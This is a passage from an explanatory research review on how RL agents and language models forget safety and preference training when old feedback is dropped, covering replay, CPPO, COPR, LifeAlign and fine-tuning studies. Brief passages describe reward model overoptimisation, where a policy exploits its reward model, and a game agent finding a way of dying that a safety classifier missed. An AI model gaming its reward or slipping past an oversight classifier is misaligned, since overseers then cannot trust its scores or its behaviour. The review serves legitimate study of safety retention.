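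Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tested whether a model keeps solving these mastered prompts. They trained a model on reasoning problems about images and rechecked problems it had earlier solved on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks, or about 21%, the model now got some attempts wrong, even though this training run was already revisiting solved problems to prevent that. In a separate test, they started from one saved copy of the model and compared revisiting a set of mastered problems immediately with revisiting them 5 to 40 training steps later. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind in how many of them it still solved on every attempt.

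A model's own progress can cause forgetting even when the data stay the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers that models produced during reinforcement learning. They trained two fresh copies of each model on the same answers, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. For each problem, they compared each copy's final success rate with the best it had reached during training. In all six comparisons, the copy trained in the original order had fallen further below its best. On programming problems, one small Llama model ended 12.4 points below its best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and code, so it remains unclear whether models lose safety behaviour as quickly as they lose these skills.

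Reinforcement learning can repair this damage. Once a group contains a wrong answer, its advantages are no longer zero, and training makes that answer less likely. In the medicines example, the correction cut the fault from 1% of answers to 0.01%. With eight answers per prompt, about 0.08% of groups would contain a bad one, which is less than one of the 1,000 medicine prompts in the weekly sample. If the fault rose back to 1%, about 77 of those prompts would contain a bad answer and produce a correction. A fault on common prompts should therefore settle at a low rate. The question about the unusual drug combination would not be protected this way, because it would almost never be in the sample.

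The repair also requires a way to recognise the bad answer. Software can check a mathematical result, but a chatbot's answers are often scored by a reward model, and one retrained without the old preference pairs may score the dangerous answer too highly. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a similar problem in image generation, where one network improves synthetic pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. If the second network is trained only on the latest synthetic pictures, it can stop detecting old flaws, and the first may start producing them again. The remedy was to draw half of the second network's synthetic pictures from a store of older ones. By analogy, old feedback may be most important to keep for training the reward model.

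### Game-playing agents that repeated old disasters

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the problem directly, in agents that learned to play simple games (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2018, first released in 2016). Each agent used a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from a replay buffer, a store of experiences that typically drops the oldest as new ones arrive. An agent that has learned to avoid disasters fills the buffer with safe play. Once the disasters have left the buffer, nothing keeps the network's estimates low for the actions that led to them.

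In one test game, an agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. The agent soon learned to turn back in time. With further training, it began to walk uphill from every position and kept falling off. Lipton and colleagues argue that storing every past experience wouldn't prevent this, because disasters would be diluted to a vanishingly small share of the data.

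They proposed adding a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a situation will lead to disaster within a few moves. After each disaster, the agent adds the moments before it to a permanent danger store. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this store, however rare disasters have become. The main network then learns to predict

reward + best estimated future reward − λ × *F*

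where *F* is the fear model's probability for the next situation and λ sets the size of the penalty. The fear model does roughly what a reward model does if the developer keeps its old preference pairs.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents with fear models did far better than ordinary agents at balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also scored higher in three Atari games, though in one of them, Seaquest, they lost lives about as often as ordinary agents.

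The fear model adds more than memory, because it also signals danger several moves before a disaster. Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, training the ordinary agent more often on its stored disasters, which is a closer test of whether keeping old feedback is enough. That agent did no better than one without the extra training, so keeping the old feedback wasn't enough in this case.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, looked more closely at the forgetting, this time with human feedback. They trained an agent to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game, and made the area near the bottom of the screen off limits. For about four hours a person watched every frame and blocked any move into the forbidden area, and each blocked attempt cost the agent a penalty. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. The agent mastered the game without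 ever entering the area, but it kept trying to. To find out why, the researchers switched off the agent's learning, and separately removed the randomness in its choice of moves:

| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per game while learning | Attempts per game with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely move | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent's attempts at forbidden moves fell only when learning stopped. While the agent was still learning, its probability of trying one varied between about one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game.

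This agent's algorithm learns from fresh experience and stores no old games, so the agent in effect had a very short window. Continued training brought the forbidden moves back, but Saunders and colleagues did not test an agent that kept old penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping them would have prevented this.

Saunders and colleagues measured how quickly correcting a mistake removes the evidence of it. At first, about one observation in 166 was an attempt at a forbidden move. After 200,000 frames, about one in 100,000 was. Collecting the 120 examples used to train the classifier took four hours with a new agent. They estimated that it would have taken 110 days with an agent that had already learned to avoid the area.

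### Storing the mistakes

Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) had more success with stored mistakes in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*. They trained agents to drive fast laps in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport and penalized them for leaving the track. As the agents improved, they left the track so rarely that the buffer of past experience contained almost no examples of it. After driving cleanly for a while, the agents would start cutting corners, collect penalties and learn to stay on the track again.

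The researchers then reserved 1% of the buffer and 1% of each training batch for episodes in which the car left the track and returned, including the seconds before it left. Late in training, the share of tested policies that drove without a penalty rose from 74.7% to 88.9%. The worst run with reserved examples left the track less often than the best run without them. Average best lap times differed by less than 0.2 seconds.

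This experiment is fairly close to the ideal test, since the task and the learning algorithm were the same with and without the protected examples. But the penalties came from the game, not people, and the agents generated their own new data, so the two groups did not train on identical experience. Storing the lead-up to disasters may help explain why this method worked when Lipton and colleagues' extra practice on disasters did not. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which also trains a classifier to imitate a human overseer, similarly recommends storing unsafe examples separately and sampling them more often.

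Recreating the circumstances of a crash had less effect. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting walls or another vehicle. The car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, so they saved the starting position of each episode that ended badly and sometimes began new episodes from there. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve. A car that crashed less often but also reached fewer targets could have the same average, so we can't tell from this result whether crashes became rarer. Ferguson and Law called their method naive and thought a better version might work.

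A developer can also store mistakes outside the network. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) gave an agent a table of every catastrophic action it had taken and the situation it was in at the time. The agent checked the table before each move and couldn't repeat a listed action in the same situation. In a small grid world with hidden lava, this method never repeated a mistake and was the only one to find the best route reliably. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing one table learned about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

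The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the agent can recognise exactly the same situation when it recurs, has room for the whole table, and knows which action caused the disaster. Shperberg and colleagues suggest saving memory by removing mistakes that agents rarely encounter, reasoning that better policies won't repeat them. This is a form of feedback expiry, and it relies on the policy not getting worse again.

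### What carries over to language models

The drift also occurs in models with extensive pre-training. Those that Qin and Shen's teams studied still got worse at problems they had once solved. Earlier work found that broad prior training reduces interference, which is a reason to expect less forgetting than in a small game-playing network, though still some. Related feedback should help too. For example, preference pairs about other blood thinners might keep the warfarin answer safe after the warfarin pairs are gone.

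An exact table of mistakes wouldn't work for a language model, because people can ask about a missed tablet in thousands of ways. The model needs something that recognises the same mistake in different words, such as a classifier or a reward model, and these make errors. In another game, Road Runner, the first classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained blocked most deaths for 16 million frames, until the agent found a new way of dying that earned extra points and that the classifier missed. They cut the death rate by a factor of 20 by correcting errors in the stored labels and retraining the classifier, which they could do only because they had kept the human feedback.

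Chatbots also differ from game-playing agents in how they get evidence. A game-playing agent that stays away from the top of the hill gets no further experience of it, whereas a chatbot's users decide what to ask. Step four of the argument is therefore weaker for chatbots than for games, at least on common prompts. Coding agents are closer to game-playing agents, because their own actions determine many of the situations they face.

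The racing agents, however, soon relearned to stay on the track because games penalise a repeated mistake immediately. A chatbot's mistake is penalised only after someone recognises and reports it, so a fault that returned could last much longer.

Games can also reward the agent for moving towards the disaster. On the hill, reward increases all the way to the edge, and cutting a corner saves time. Some chatbot faults can be rewarded too. Users often like flattery, so if a developer dropped the old feedback against it, new ratings could bring it back, and the people who enjoyed it would have little reason to complain. But few users would reward advice to double a dose of warfarin if they knew it was dangerous, so that fault would have to return mainly through drift, which could take many rounds of training or never happen.

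## Experiments that keep or discard preference data between training rounds

A few teams have trained language models for several rounds with and without the old preference data, though most measured general quality rather than safety. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) came closest to the ideal test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, because in one set of experiments they varied only which rounds' data they used to train the reward model.

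### Latest data, all data or a sample

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied overoptimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Repeating RLHF should reduce the problem, because each round collects labels on the kinds of answers the policy has just learned to write.

The experiments used small models. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators and labelled one answer as better. A new reward model then trained on these labels, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most tests and 160 million in some. Each experiment ran for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

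The three versions differed in what the reward model trained on. By the fourth round, they compared as follows:

| Data for the reward model | Pairs in round four | Pairs from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fixed-size sample from all rounds | 1,000 | about 750 |
| All rounds | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The policy did best when the reward model trained on all the data. Training the reward model on a fixed-size sample worked only slightly better than training it on the latest data alone. All three were much better than stopping after one round. In the first round, a policy that moved very far from its starting point received a negative score from the labelling model. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive in every version.

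The sample and the latest data contained the same number of pairs, so the small difference between them is the best estimate of what old pairs add apart from increasing the amount of data. Using all the data produced a larger gain, but with four times as many pairs. Wolf and colleagues attribute this gain to the amount of data, which fits an earlier finding that reward models trained on more data are harder to exploit. They did not run a fourth version with 4,000 pairs all written by the latest policy, which would have tested this directly. They also had only four seeds for the latest-data version, so its narrow loss to the sample could be due to chance.

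In this experiment, the policy answered the same instructions in every round, so discarding the first round's data lost some older answers but no topics. The labelling model's preferences also stayed the same, which removes the usual reason for discounting old labels with a method like non-stationary DPO. In a live service, a preference pair about warfarin from the first round might have no counterpart in the fourth, and this experiment didn't test the effect of losing such a pair.

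The policy also restarted from the same supervised checkpoint in every round, so old feedback could affect it only through the reward model and, indirectly, by influencing which answers were put up for labelling. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the comparison doesn't apply to developers who continue training from the last version. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, using the fixed-size sample, they got the worst results of all. A policy that had learned to exploit one reward model did not recover when it trained against the next. They did not repeat that test with the latest data or all the data, so we don't know whether dropping old pairs would have made the results worse.

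The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old preference pairs. They trained the policy on either the average or the lowest of the scores from every round's reward model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both methods came close to the result of keeping all the data by the fourth round. A developer who has to delete old pairs might therefore recover some of their value by keeping the reward models trained on them, if those models are large enough.

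All these scores measure how well the policy follows ordinary instructions, as judged by the labelling model. The researchers did not test whether the policy complied with harmful requests.

### Training on one preference and then another

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied developers' other option, continuing from the last checkpoint without the old data. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already post-trained, and trained it with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, using none of the first stage's pairs in the second. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights, equal in number to about 1% of the model's total.

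They did this with four datasets, in both orders. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two qualities, but many of its harmlessness comparisons pair a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes harmlessness easier to learn. They took ratings of detail and coherence from HelpSteer2, and ratings of instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback.

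They measured accuracy by checking, for each test pair, whether the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original Llama model did. A model that hadn't changed would score 50%. A pair counted as wrong is one where the model has moved away from the preferred answer, though it may still favour that answer.

The table shows accuracy on whichever preference the model learned first. The last column comes from the runs in the opposite order, at the point where the model had trained only on the other preference:

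| Dataset and order | After first stage | After second stage | Trained only on the second preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
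| HelpSteer2: detail, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then detail | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

In the first HH-RLHF run, harmlessness training raised accuracy by 17 points, and about two thirds of that gain remained after helpfulness training. When the model was trained on helpfulness first, only about a third of that gain remained after harmlessness training. Both UltraFeedback preferences improved during the second stage, because training on either one also teaches most of the other.

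The last column shows roughly what would happen if the developer restarted from the original model and trained only on the new data. For HH-RLHF harmlessness, restarting gives 41.1%, while continuing from the harmlessness-trained checkpoint gives 61.4%. Neither case used the old pairs in the second stage, so the 20-point advantage comes from the checkpoint's weights alone. Under the idealised formula for continual alignment, the model would have kept everything it learned from the old pairs, but in this run it kept most of it.

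How much harmlessness a model loses also depends on the content of the new data. In HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone reduced harmlessness below the original model's level. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the helpful answers are mostly benign, the same kind of training raised harmlessness to 73.5%, which may help explain why the effects of earlier harmlessness training lasted so well there. New feedback that rewards direct answers might weaken the warfarin correction, while new feedback about other medicines might reinforce it.

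Bhandari and colleagues also looked at why the earlier preferences faded. If the later training directly opposed the earlier training, each step would tend to reverse what the model had already learned. They compared the directions of the weight changes from the earlier and later training at several points and found them almost perpendicular in all eight runs. This suggests that the preferences faded mostly as a side effect of changing the weights for another purpose, though Bhandari and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive. The last step of the argument about disappearing feedback relies on this kind of drift.

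No version of the experiment kept the old pairs during the second stage, so the results can't show how much of the loss keeping them would have prevented. With 1,000 test pairs, each HH-RLHF score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the drops of 5.6 and 10.7 points are too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs. But the experiment used a single random seed, and another training run might have produced different drops.

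### What an average can hide

The PKU-SafeRLHF model's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 95.6% to 95.9% during helpfulness training, or from about 956 correct pairs out of 1,000 to 959. This gain would result if three pairs went from wrong to right and no others changed, or if 44 went from wrong to right and 41 from right to wrong. If the warfarin pair were one of the 41, the model would have lost that correction even though its harmlessness accuracy rose.

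Bhandari and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer in each pair before and after the second stage, but did not count how many pairs switched. In that same PKU-SafeRLHF run, the preference for the safer answer grew stronger in 71.8% of pairs and weakened or stayed the same in the rest. In the HH-RLHF run that began with helpfulness, the preference grew stronger in only 39.3% of pairs. It weakened most in the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident.

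When a model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness first, the average margin in favour of the helpful answer rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during later harmlessness training, but the share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. A minority of pairs with very large gains can raise the average while many others fall below zero.

A developer who wants to know whether a particular correction has survived therefore has to test that correction. Old preference pairs can serve as test questions, which is one practical reason to keep them after dropping them from training.

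### CPPO: holding on without old data

Some researchers have designed training methods to limit this kind of forgetting. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, assumed that the developer can't use any old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. They adapted PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF, to protect good existing behaviour while the model learns something new.

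For every answer the policy writes during training, CPPO looks at how likely the answer was and how high it scored. It then sets two weights, α for learning and β for retention. Leaving out a technical term, the policy maximises

α × (usual PPO objective) − β × (log new probability − log old probability)²

The second part penalises the policy for giving an answer a different probability than the previous round's policy did. If an answer is both likely and high-scoring, CPPO raises both weights to preserve the good behaviour. If a likely answer scores badly, CPPO raises α and lowers β so that the policy can unlearn it. If an answer is both unlikely and low-scoring, CPPO lowers both weights and largely ignores it.

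The only task was summarising Reddit posts. The first round used posts about relationships, and the second used posts from 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking. None of the preferences concerned harmlessness.

The reward models in this study show the effect of dropping old pairs more clearly than Meta's do. After the first round, the reward model agreed with people's choices on relationship posts 74.4% of the time. After further training on only the new posts, agreement fell to 69.7%. It fell only to 72.0% with a standard technique that discourages changes to the weights most important for the old task. At Meta, where each new reward model trained on old and new batches together, agreement on the old pairs rose slightly. This contrast is consistent with the idea that keeping old pairs protects the reward model, although the tasks and models were very different.

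The policies followed the same pattern. A larger reward model, trained on preferences from both rounds, scored their summaries. With ordinary PPO and only the new data, the score on relationship posts fell by 0.144 in the second round, about 13% of what RLHF had added in the first. When the researchers retrained on data from both rounds, the score fell by 0.061. Keeping the old data prevented more than half of the loss, although the retrained models also had more data in total.

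With CPPO, the score on the old posts rose by about 0.16, even though the method replayed no old data. CPPO already scored 3.18 against ordinary PPO's 2.63 after the first round, before there was anything to forget, so part of its overall lead doesn't come from better retention. Zhang and colleagues found ordinary PPO unstable on these small models, and CPPO's weights also made training steadier.

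The two rounds were also very similar. Training on summaries of travel posts in the second round could easily improve the model's summaries of relationship posts from the first. CPPO applies its retention penalty to answers the policy writes in the new round, so it directly protects behaviour only on the new prompts. If that round includes no prompts about missed doses, the penalty never applies to the warfarin answer.

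### COPR: a small store of old preferences

Han Zhang also led the work on COPR, which does keep some old examples. It builds on the earlier formula for the ideal policy, in which a reward multiplies the odds of each answer. COPR applies the formula only to the answers annotators have ranked and assigns rewards directly from the ranking. With two answers, the better one gets +½ and the worse one −½. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the target probability of the better answer is 73%.

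A target is useful because the model can reach it and stop. DPO has no such stopping point, because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers its loss. If a developer replays the same few old pairs in every round, the model can overfit them, learning those exact examples at the expense of the general preference they illustrate.

At the start of each new round, COPR measures how far the model is from its targets on the stored examples from each earlier task, and uses that distance as the task's limit. It gives a task's examples more weight if training pushes the model past that limit, and less if the model stays within it. The old examples therefore affect training mainly when the model starts to forget them.

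Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 7B with three tasks in sequence. The first was answering questions from HH-RLHF, the second was summarising Reddit posts, and the third was continuing film reviews in a positive tone. COPR normally stored 5% of the data from earlier tasks. The researchers also ran versions that used the old examples differently or not at all, which makes this one of the closest comparisons to the ideal test:

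| Use of old examples | Average score at the end | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| Ordinary replay | 0.755 | 0.031 |
| COPR's limits | 0.774 | 0.029 |

All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit came from having the old examples at all, and COPR's way of using them added a little more. Storing 1% of the old data reduced the loss from 0.054 to 0.041, and storing 2% reduced it to 0.022. The loss was 0.029 with 5% stored and 0.019 with 10%, so storing more than the first few percent had no clear further benefit.

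The comparison with plain sequential training is less informative because that baseline learned only by imitating the preferred answers, so it differed from COPR in more than its use of old data. The baseline lost 0.043 on earlier tasks and finished with an average score of 0.720. DPO with the same 5% replay is a fairer comparison. It finished at 0.758, below COPR, but lost slightly less on earlier tasks (0.024), so COPR's higher average came from learning the tasks better rather than forgetting them less.

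Only the HH-RLHF task involves harmlessness, and it mixes harmlessness with helpfulness. The scores come from a general preference model rather than a safety test, so a model could score higher by becoming more useful on ordinary questions even if it became less careful on dangerous ones.

A small random sample of old data can preserve a common lesson, such as how to write a summary, because almost any handful of examples illustrates it. The sample is much more likely to miss rare corrections. If ten pairs in the old data concern warfarin, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of including none of them. A developer who wanted to keep that correction would have to select some of those pairs deliberately.

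### LifeAlign: six tasks in a row

The CPPO and COPR experiments each used only two or three tasks. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six, in this order: general instruction-following, question answering in various fields, harmlessness (HH-RLHF), helpfulness (HH-RLHF), harmlessness again (Safe-RLHF), and truthfulness.

LifeAlign limits forgetting in three ways. It replays old data more heavily than COPR, adding a random 20% of each finished task to a store that it mixes into later training. It also changes the DPO loss so that the model spends little effort on pairs it already gets right:

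loss = −(1 − σ(*r*))² × log σ(*r*)

Here *r* is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, compared with a reference model. If the margin on a stored warfarin pair is 3, the extra factor is about 0.002, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If later training reverses the margin to −3, the factor rises to about 0.9 and the pair has nearly its full effect. As in COPR, an old example has little influence until the model begins to forget it.

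The third part of LifeAlign edits the weights after each task. It first removes the smaller components of the weight change, assuming they are mostly noise. It then halves the part of the remaining change that lies along directions earlier tasks used, and keeps the rest, which is less likely to disturb what the model learned earlier.

Li and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing each task's score at the end with its score just after the model had learned it. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.4 points with plain sequential training and 4.5 points with ordinary replay, but rose by 0.9 points with LifeAlign. LifeAlign's average final score was 37.7, compared with 22.3 for plain sequential training and 38.0 for training the same model on all six tasks at once.

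The weight editing appears to matter most. Earlier scores, as measured by an automated judge, fell by 7.0 points when the researchers removed both the modified loss and the editing. Restoring only the loss reduced the fall to 4.5 points, and restoring only the editing reduced it to almost zero.

This study also tested CPPO, which lost 8.4 points on earlier tasks in Li and colleagues' own implementation, better than plain sequential training but worse than simple replay. CPPO had seemed to prevent forgetting completely when the only change was from one kind of Reddit post to another. It forgot much more across six quite different tasks, at least on this model, which suggests that a method that keeps no old data is more fragile than the original results implied.

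We can't tell from the published scores what happened to harmlessness, because Li and colleagues averaged over all the tasks and reported no separate figure for the two safety datasets. Two of the three measures they used count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a harmful answer that repeats much of the reference could score higher than a good refusal in different words.

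LifeAlign's store also has a fixed size and drops its oldest examples once it is full. Over enough rounds, it would hold only recent examples, like the windows that caused trouble for the game-playing agents, and the early harmlessness pairs would be among the first dropped. Six tasks may be too few to show whether the weight editing alone could preserve what the model learned from those pairs.

### From forgotten preferences to safety

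Models in these experiments often lost part of what they had learned when old preference data was dropped, and keeping even a few percent of it usually prevented much of the loss. The loss ranged from nothing to most of the original gain, depending mainly on how the new preferences related to the old ones. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much a chatbot would lose in its next monthly update.

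Switching from harmlessness to film reviews is a much sharper change than going from one month's user feedback to the next, so it probably causes more forgetting. Wolf and colleagues' experiment has the opposite problem, because every round covered the same instructions. Real feedback probably changes between rounds by an amount somewhere between the two.

The harmlessness results also reflect the model's preferences rather than its behaviour, because Bhandari and colleagues measured how likely it was to produce answers someone else had written and did not have it write its own. Harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, but the attack success rate might have doubled or stayed the same. Llama 3.1 had been through safety training before the experiment, which could keep it refusing harmful requests even after it ranked some pairs less accurately. None of the five studies reported an attack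 success rate or an over-refusal rate.

Researchers could run the ideal test with fairly little compute by adapting Wolf and colleagues' design, since all four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor. They would introduce harmlessness pairs only in the first round, then keep those pairs in the training data of one reward model and drop them from that of another. But a 410-million-parameter policy is probably too small to behave much like a modern chatbot, so a convincing test would need a larger model.

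## What happens to safety training when later fine-tuning leaves it out

Safety researchers have often measured attack success rates, usually after fine-tuning a safety-trained model on something else. The new data leave out the old safety feedback because they cover other subjects, such as mathematics or reading comprehension, not because anyone decided to expire it.

Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that most developers keep their safety measures private, so companies that customise a model through a developer's fine-tuning service usually have no old safety data to mix in.

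### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so this is a fairly strict version of the attack success rate.

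After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the 330 requests. Both models became less safe on every harmless dataset in the study. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. The original safety data may have covered these categories less thoroughly, though Qi and colleagues could not confirm this.

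They also tried mixing safety examples, each a harmful request with a refusal, into the Alpaca data:

| Safety examples added | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Adding the first 250 examples reduced harmful answers by about a third. With 330 requests, each figure has a sampling error of just over two points, so the differences between the last three rows are too small to interpret. All the mixed models remained less safe than the original.

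This comes close to comparing a model that kept its safety feedback with one that lost it, but the safety examples came from another team's published dataset, not from OpenAI's original feedback. The model also learned from them by imitation, whereas much of its original safety training used RLHF. Keeping the original feedback might have worked better.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals in two ways. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or it may learn from the data to comply, since every Alpaca example shows an assistant doing as it was told. New human feedback on any subject could cause forgetting, but it would have the second effect only if it mostly rewarded compliance.

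### Which training comes last

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues trained a model on pairs of tasks in both orders. One task in each pair was a quiz on school science or common sense. The other was a safety task: judging whether a statement about a demographic group was toxic, answering questions designed to expose stereotypes, or replying gracefully after someone objected to an offensive remark. They trained the model for 100 steps on each task and repeated every run with three random seeds.

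The table averages the results over the three quizzes:

| Safety task | Safety accuracy lost when the quiz came second (points) | Quiz accuracy lost when safety came second (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Stereotypes | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Replies to objections | 2.8 | −0.2 |

In all nine pairs, later training on the quiz hurt performance on the safety task more than later safety training hurt performance on the quiz. In the worst case, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from 98% to 51% after training on a common-sense quiz. Guessing among the three options would give 33%.

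Some of the loss may come from confusion about the form of the answer. Accuracy on toxic statements fell from 91% to 53%, barely better than guessing, after fine-tuning on the one quiz that also had only two possible answers. The experiment also did not involve refusals. Ung and colleagues used the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no chat training, so that refusals would not affect the scores.

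They explain the effect of order partly by how sensitive each task is to small changes in the weights. If training on the first task has settled at a point where its loss is near a minimum, later training can raise that loss by roughly

increase in loss ≤ ½ × ρ × (distance the weights move)²

where ρ measures how sharply the loss rises around that point. Two of the three safety tasks ended at much sharper points than the quizzes did, so the same movement could do them more harm. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although six is a small number from which to draw a general rule. Using a higher learning rate in the second stage, which makes each step larger, also increased forgetting.

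Accuracy fell more for statements about some groups than others. When the model was trained on a quiz after training on toxic statements, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever quiz was used. In the most uneven case, accuracy for one group fell about 10 points more than the average. A developer who tracked only the average would miss this difference, just as an average over preference pairs can hide the loss of a single correction.

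A developer who updates a model every month can't solve the problem by putting safety training last, because next month's training will follow it. But each round could end with a little safety training. Ung and colleagues found that retraining on a random 5% of the original safety data after the quiz nearly restored the model's earlier accuracy. This requires the developer to have kept some of that data.

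### Which new examples do most damage

Another approach is to leave out the new examples that do most harm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for these examples by measuring how strongly each one pulls on the model's weights. For every training example, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing each weight would alter the loss, and then took its overall size:

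*Gᵢ* = ‖gradient of the loss on example *i*‖

*G* is usually large when the model would have answered very differently from the example.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random set. They then measured the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
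|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

All the groups had the same number of examples, so the differences come from which examples the researchers chose. Compared with random selection, choosing examples near the median avoided about two thirds of the rise for Qwen and three quarters for Llama.

The examples with the largest gradients had ordinary, harmless subjects and short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words) against 55 for examples near the median. Many involved classifying something or finding a fact in a passage. A chat model tends to answer at length, so training it to reply with a word or two requires a large change. Training on these examples also made the model's answers more like those of its pre-trained version, which had no safety training.

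If short answers have the same effect in preference training, a change in users' tastes could accidentally weaken safety. For example, if users began to prefer brief replies, annotators might rewrite the chatbot's long answers as single sentences. Training on these rewrites could make the warfarin answer less safe even if none of them mentioned medicines. The effect would probably be smaller if annotators instead chose between answers the model had written, because those are closer to what it already produces.

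The researchers turned the finding into a filter. In each batch, it first discards examples whose loss is unusually high or low, then keeps the fifth of the batch with gradients closest to the median of the remaining examples. They tested it on models trained in turn on Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rates below are averages over the four stages and three random seeds:

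| Model | All examples | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random subset is the fairer comparison because training on less data does less damage whichever examples remain. For Llama, almost half of the filter's apparent benefit comes from training on fewer examples. The filtered models did about as well on the new tasks as models trained on the random subset, or better. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients preserved even more safety but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

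Limiting the size of each training step helped much less. The best such limit left Qwen 2.5 with an attack success rate of 31.2%, so the choice of training examples seems to matter more than step size.

The researchers put Dolly first to reduce excessive refusals, and some of the rise in attack success rates may have been a side effect of this. They did not report an over-refusal rate, so we can't tell how much.

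The filter works without old safety data, so a developer who had deleted the original feedback could still use it, though training would take about 50% longer. However, the filter could discard valuable corrections. A new preference pair about a dangerous answer may have a large gradient because the model is confidently wrong. To keep such pairs, a developer would have to identify safety corrections and exempt them from the filter.

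### The alignment tax

With the alignment tax, human feedback does the overwriting, and the usual remedy was also to bring back some of the earlier data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. In simplified form, and leaving out the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, training maximised

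average reward + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

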